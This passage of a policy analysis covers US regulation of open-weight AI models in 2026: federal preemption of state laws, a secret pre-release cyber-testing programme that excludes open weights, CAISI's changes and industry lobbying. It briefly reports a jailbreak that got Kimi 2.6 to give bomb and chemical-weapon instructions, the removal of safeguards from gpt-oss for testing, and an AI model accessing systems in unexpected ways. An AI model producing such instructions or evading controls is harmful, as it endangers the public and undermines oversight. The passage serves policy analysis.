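SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Trump administration has tried several times since 2025 to override state AI laws, but none of these attempts has become a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order issued in December 2025, after an earlier attempt had failed. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argued that existing federal law overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority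 to do this.

The White House asked Congress in March to replace state laws that it considered too burdensome. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, complained of "50 different state regulatory regimes" in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). His complaint applies less to these three laws, which share most of their definitions and publication duties. A company could use largely the same framework and transparency report in all three states, but it would have to meet different deadlines and filing rules.

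In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a discussion draft that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft kept the $500 million revenue threshold, so it would have done little about smaller open developers.

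Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. But on 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. With open models, it could be hard to tell which law is more protective. For example, a state might require a fine-tuning test before a developer publishes weights but allow more time to report incidents than the federal rule does.

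Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. They will take control in January 2027, the month the New York and Illinois laws start to apply. That makes a simple ban on state rules less likely, although President Trump could still veto a bill that keeps them. For now, developers have to plan for all three laws.

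## The US federal testing programme that leaves out open weights

The federal government has its own voluntary programme, in which developers of the most capable AI models can let government experts test a new model's hacking ability before release. When White House staff explained the rules to companies on 4 August 2026, the programme covered only closed models.

President Trump set up the programme on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order does not mention open weights. A separate framework, which federal agencies wrote to carry out the order, excludes them. The White House has not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

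### What the programme provides

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives a detailed account of the August briefing, which can be compared with the order:

| | Executive order | Framework, as Axios' sources describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models whose hacking ability passes a secret threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Who is responsible | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |
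| Length of government access | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners | 30 days before release |
| Protection of the model | Terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Open weights | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restrictions on open models after release |

The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, organisations that get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. The public might therefore not get a model until well over 30 days after the government first sees it. The order's tests cover cyberattacks but not biology. Axios' sources say the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

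The order does not require anyone to publish test results. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The framework is also private. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official defending this by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be good reasons to keep the tests secret but sees none for hiding how the programme works (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). He is right to separate the two, because an attacker could learn something from the test questions but hardly anything from the length of a review or the rule on open weights. Another policy researcher, Sam Hammond, has requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

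The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute fixes. This could help open-source maintainers regardless of which models find the flaws. If the clearinghouse checked reports before passing them on, it would spare volunteers some of the work that AI-generated bug reports now create.

### Whether open models are still excluded

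Several news organisations confirmed the exclusion independently. Three people familiar with the policy described the exclusion to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, adds that officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would not face testing either.

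The decision may not have lasted long. Mitchell's sources said officials had told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. It is unclear whether that change took effect. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a company planning to publish weights could not check its rule on open models.

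Open models do not yet match the best American closed models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, and this may be one reason for the exclusion. But a capability threshold would leave out weaker models without a special rule for open weights, so the exclusion makes a difference only for open models capable enough that the government would otherwise want to test them.

### The earlier policy of monitoring

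The Biden administration asked whether the government should restrict open weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it regularly and act if the risks became serious enough, for example by restricting access to some weights.

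Trump revoked the order behind NTIA's report in January 2025. CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, later tested open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which was some of the work NTIA had in mind. Its published results let users see what those developers had left out of their model cards.

The centre has since stopped publishing its reports. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), Congress began asking in August why it had stopped so suddenly. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

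Some people quoted in the article argue that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and influence. Those ties could also make it harder for the centre to publish results that embarrass a company the president supports. Even if the centre continues to test open models in private, people who run those models can't see the evidence, so NTIA's approach loses much of its value to them.

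### The argument over the exclusion

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and urged policymakers not to respond by prohibiting open weights, CBS News reports. A company could sign that letter and still support a month of testing, although the letter is often treated as the case for leaving open models alone.

MacCarthy explains how safety review of open models became mixed up with the question of restricting Chinese ones. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models. Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against those restrictions. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by helping to free open models from safety review.

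The letter's main security argument is that open models help defenders and let people find and repair flaws. The Open Secure AI Alliance applies this idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open weights were "at least as likely" to make safeguards harder to develop.

The letter's argument depends on someone acting on the flaws that outsiders find, which may not happen. In a test, the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to ignore its safety training and produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News published its story. Closed models can be tricked in similar ways, so this one case doesn't show which kind is easier to protect.

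Testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't withdraw open weights if later tests find a problem. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. That makes sense for a closed service, but an open developer might need more than 30 days to retrain a model and test it again.

Testers can remove an open model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measure what the model can do without them. This avoids the common objection that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them.

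MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail a mandatory review, and to enforce the ban through cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. Critics reply that weights spread around the world within minutes, so only law-abiding companies would lose access. The ban would probably work fairly well against a model with a backdoor, since most people at risk are ordinary users who would stop downloading it. It would work much less well against a model that writes exploits, because the people most likely to misuse it are also the most willing to look for an illegal copy.

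If the current programme included open models, their users would learn little, because the results are secret. A hospital could benefit if a review led a developer to delay a dangerous release, but it could not use the review to choose between two models.

#### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells chips to companies that run AI models, so it gains when more companies can run their own. It also publishes open models and has invested in Reflection, an American start-up. Reflection says its open-weight model Beam compares favourably with GLM-5.2 on reasoning tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Google and Microsoft rent out computers on which customers can run open models, so they have a reason to sign the letter even though both also sell closed AI services.

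Closed developers would benefit from rules that slow down cheaper rivals. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that capable open models could turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. Anthropic is one of those labs, and Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. His proposal is more credible than a demand to test only Anthropic's competitors because it would burden Anthropic too, but a large company can afford a review more easily than a start-up can.

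The US government may be reluctant to publicise weaknesses in a company's model if it is promoting that model abroad. The Daily Upside reports that Washington brokered a deal in March for Reflection to help South Korea develop its own AI, as part of an effort to make allies less dependent on Chinese models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said the administration wants to support American open-source AI.

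### Chinese models and voluntary testing

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are much of the reason Washington is worried about open weights, but their Chinese developers might not join a voluntary programme even if it covered open models. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Chinese companies have less reason than American ones to seek the administration's goodwill.

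The government doesn't need a Chinese developer's permission to test a model that is already public, as CAISI's joint test of K3 with the British institute showed. But tests after release come too late to stop it, and they now help the public only if CAISI resumes publishing its results.

Axios reports that officials have also considered an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Other options were trade restrictions and an official advisory against using the models. The order could do the most for disclosure, because a host facing liability would have a strong reason to demand the developer's test results before offering a model. It could also discourage hosts from offering any Chinese model, and people could still run the weights themselves.

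### How one advocate weighed new evidence

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that people had exaggerated the models' danger. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more cyberattacks but no sudden collapse.

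A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, including flaws in widely used software such as GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs, and that some AI safety researchers had described the danger more reasonably than he had acknowledged.

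Lambert still had good reasons to keep his view. A newly disclosed flaw is not a successful attack, and disclosure often means that defenders are repairing the software. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

Lambert's original test depended too much on visible harm. He treated the warnings about open models as a prediction that the months after GLM-5.3's release could prove wrong. But attackers may take longer than a month to adopt a new tool. Investigators also often can't tell which model attackers used, which makes it hard to blame Black October on open models. Measuring the models' abilities before release gives earlier evidence, though writers like Lambert could use the measurements only if someone published them.

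### Whether unequal testing encourages open release

The exclusion could affect whether developers such as Meta publish their weights. Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the rules described on 4 August, only the older model could qualify for review, even if the newer one were better at hacking. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights should not excuse Meta from testing whether the model might attack other companies' systems.

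The programme is voluntary, so a company with a closed model can also avoid testing by declining to take part. This reduces the advantage of publishing weights. MacCarthy, however, considers the programme "voluntary in name only", since the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls or other measures. If he is right, publishing the weights lets a company escape that pressure as well as a delay of up to 30 days.

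Publishing the weights is also costly, because other companies can then sell access to the same model. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice as many as OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. OpenAI would probably lose far more by giving away its best model than by waiting a month to sell it. The exclusion is more likely to sway a company that already has good reasons to publish but is undecided about a particular model.

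The exemption could also affect whether developers sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and Mistral did with Large 4. It is unclear from public accounts of the framework whether such a model counts as closed until its weights are published. If a promise to publish them later is enough for an exemption, a developer could sell an untested model immediately and then decide not to publish the weights.

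Timing alone can't prove that a company opened a model to avoid testing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, observes that a major American lab had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks, but does not attribute the decision to the exclusion. A lab might equally want to compete with cheap Chinese models or attract programmers. If WIRED's report was right, the White House was preparing to change the rule within nine days of announcing it, which would make the exclusion unreliable for business planning.

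Other laws handle this incentive better. The three state laws treat open and closed models alike, and the EU's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The federal exclusion does roughly the reverse, since it leaves out open models only when they are capable enough for the government to want to test them.

### A transparency bill and a voluntary accord

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, would instead make developers disclose information about their models. An earlier bill with the same name, introduced in 2023, would have had the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what companies publish about training data and how their models work. This public information would help people who run open models more than a secret government test would. But documents about training data might not reveal a dangerous capability, so a useful law would also have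 to require test results.

If Congress does not pass H.R. 8094 before the new session begins in January 2027, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it. They may find more interest then. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, but it is not yet clear what Congress will do about AI.

The White House Accord of 29 September relies on companies to police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance. The Associated Press reports that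 the administration has not explained how it will monitor these commitments.

At least four of the six publish open weights, and the commitments CNA describes make no exception for open models. They include controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which could prevent incidents like the one at OpenAI while the developer still controls the model. Reflection, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not on CNA's list. Meta's auditor could ask how the company had tested Muse Spark 1.2 before publishing its weights, but none of the announced commitments requires Meta to publish the answer.
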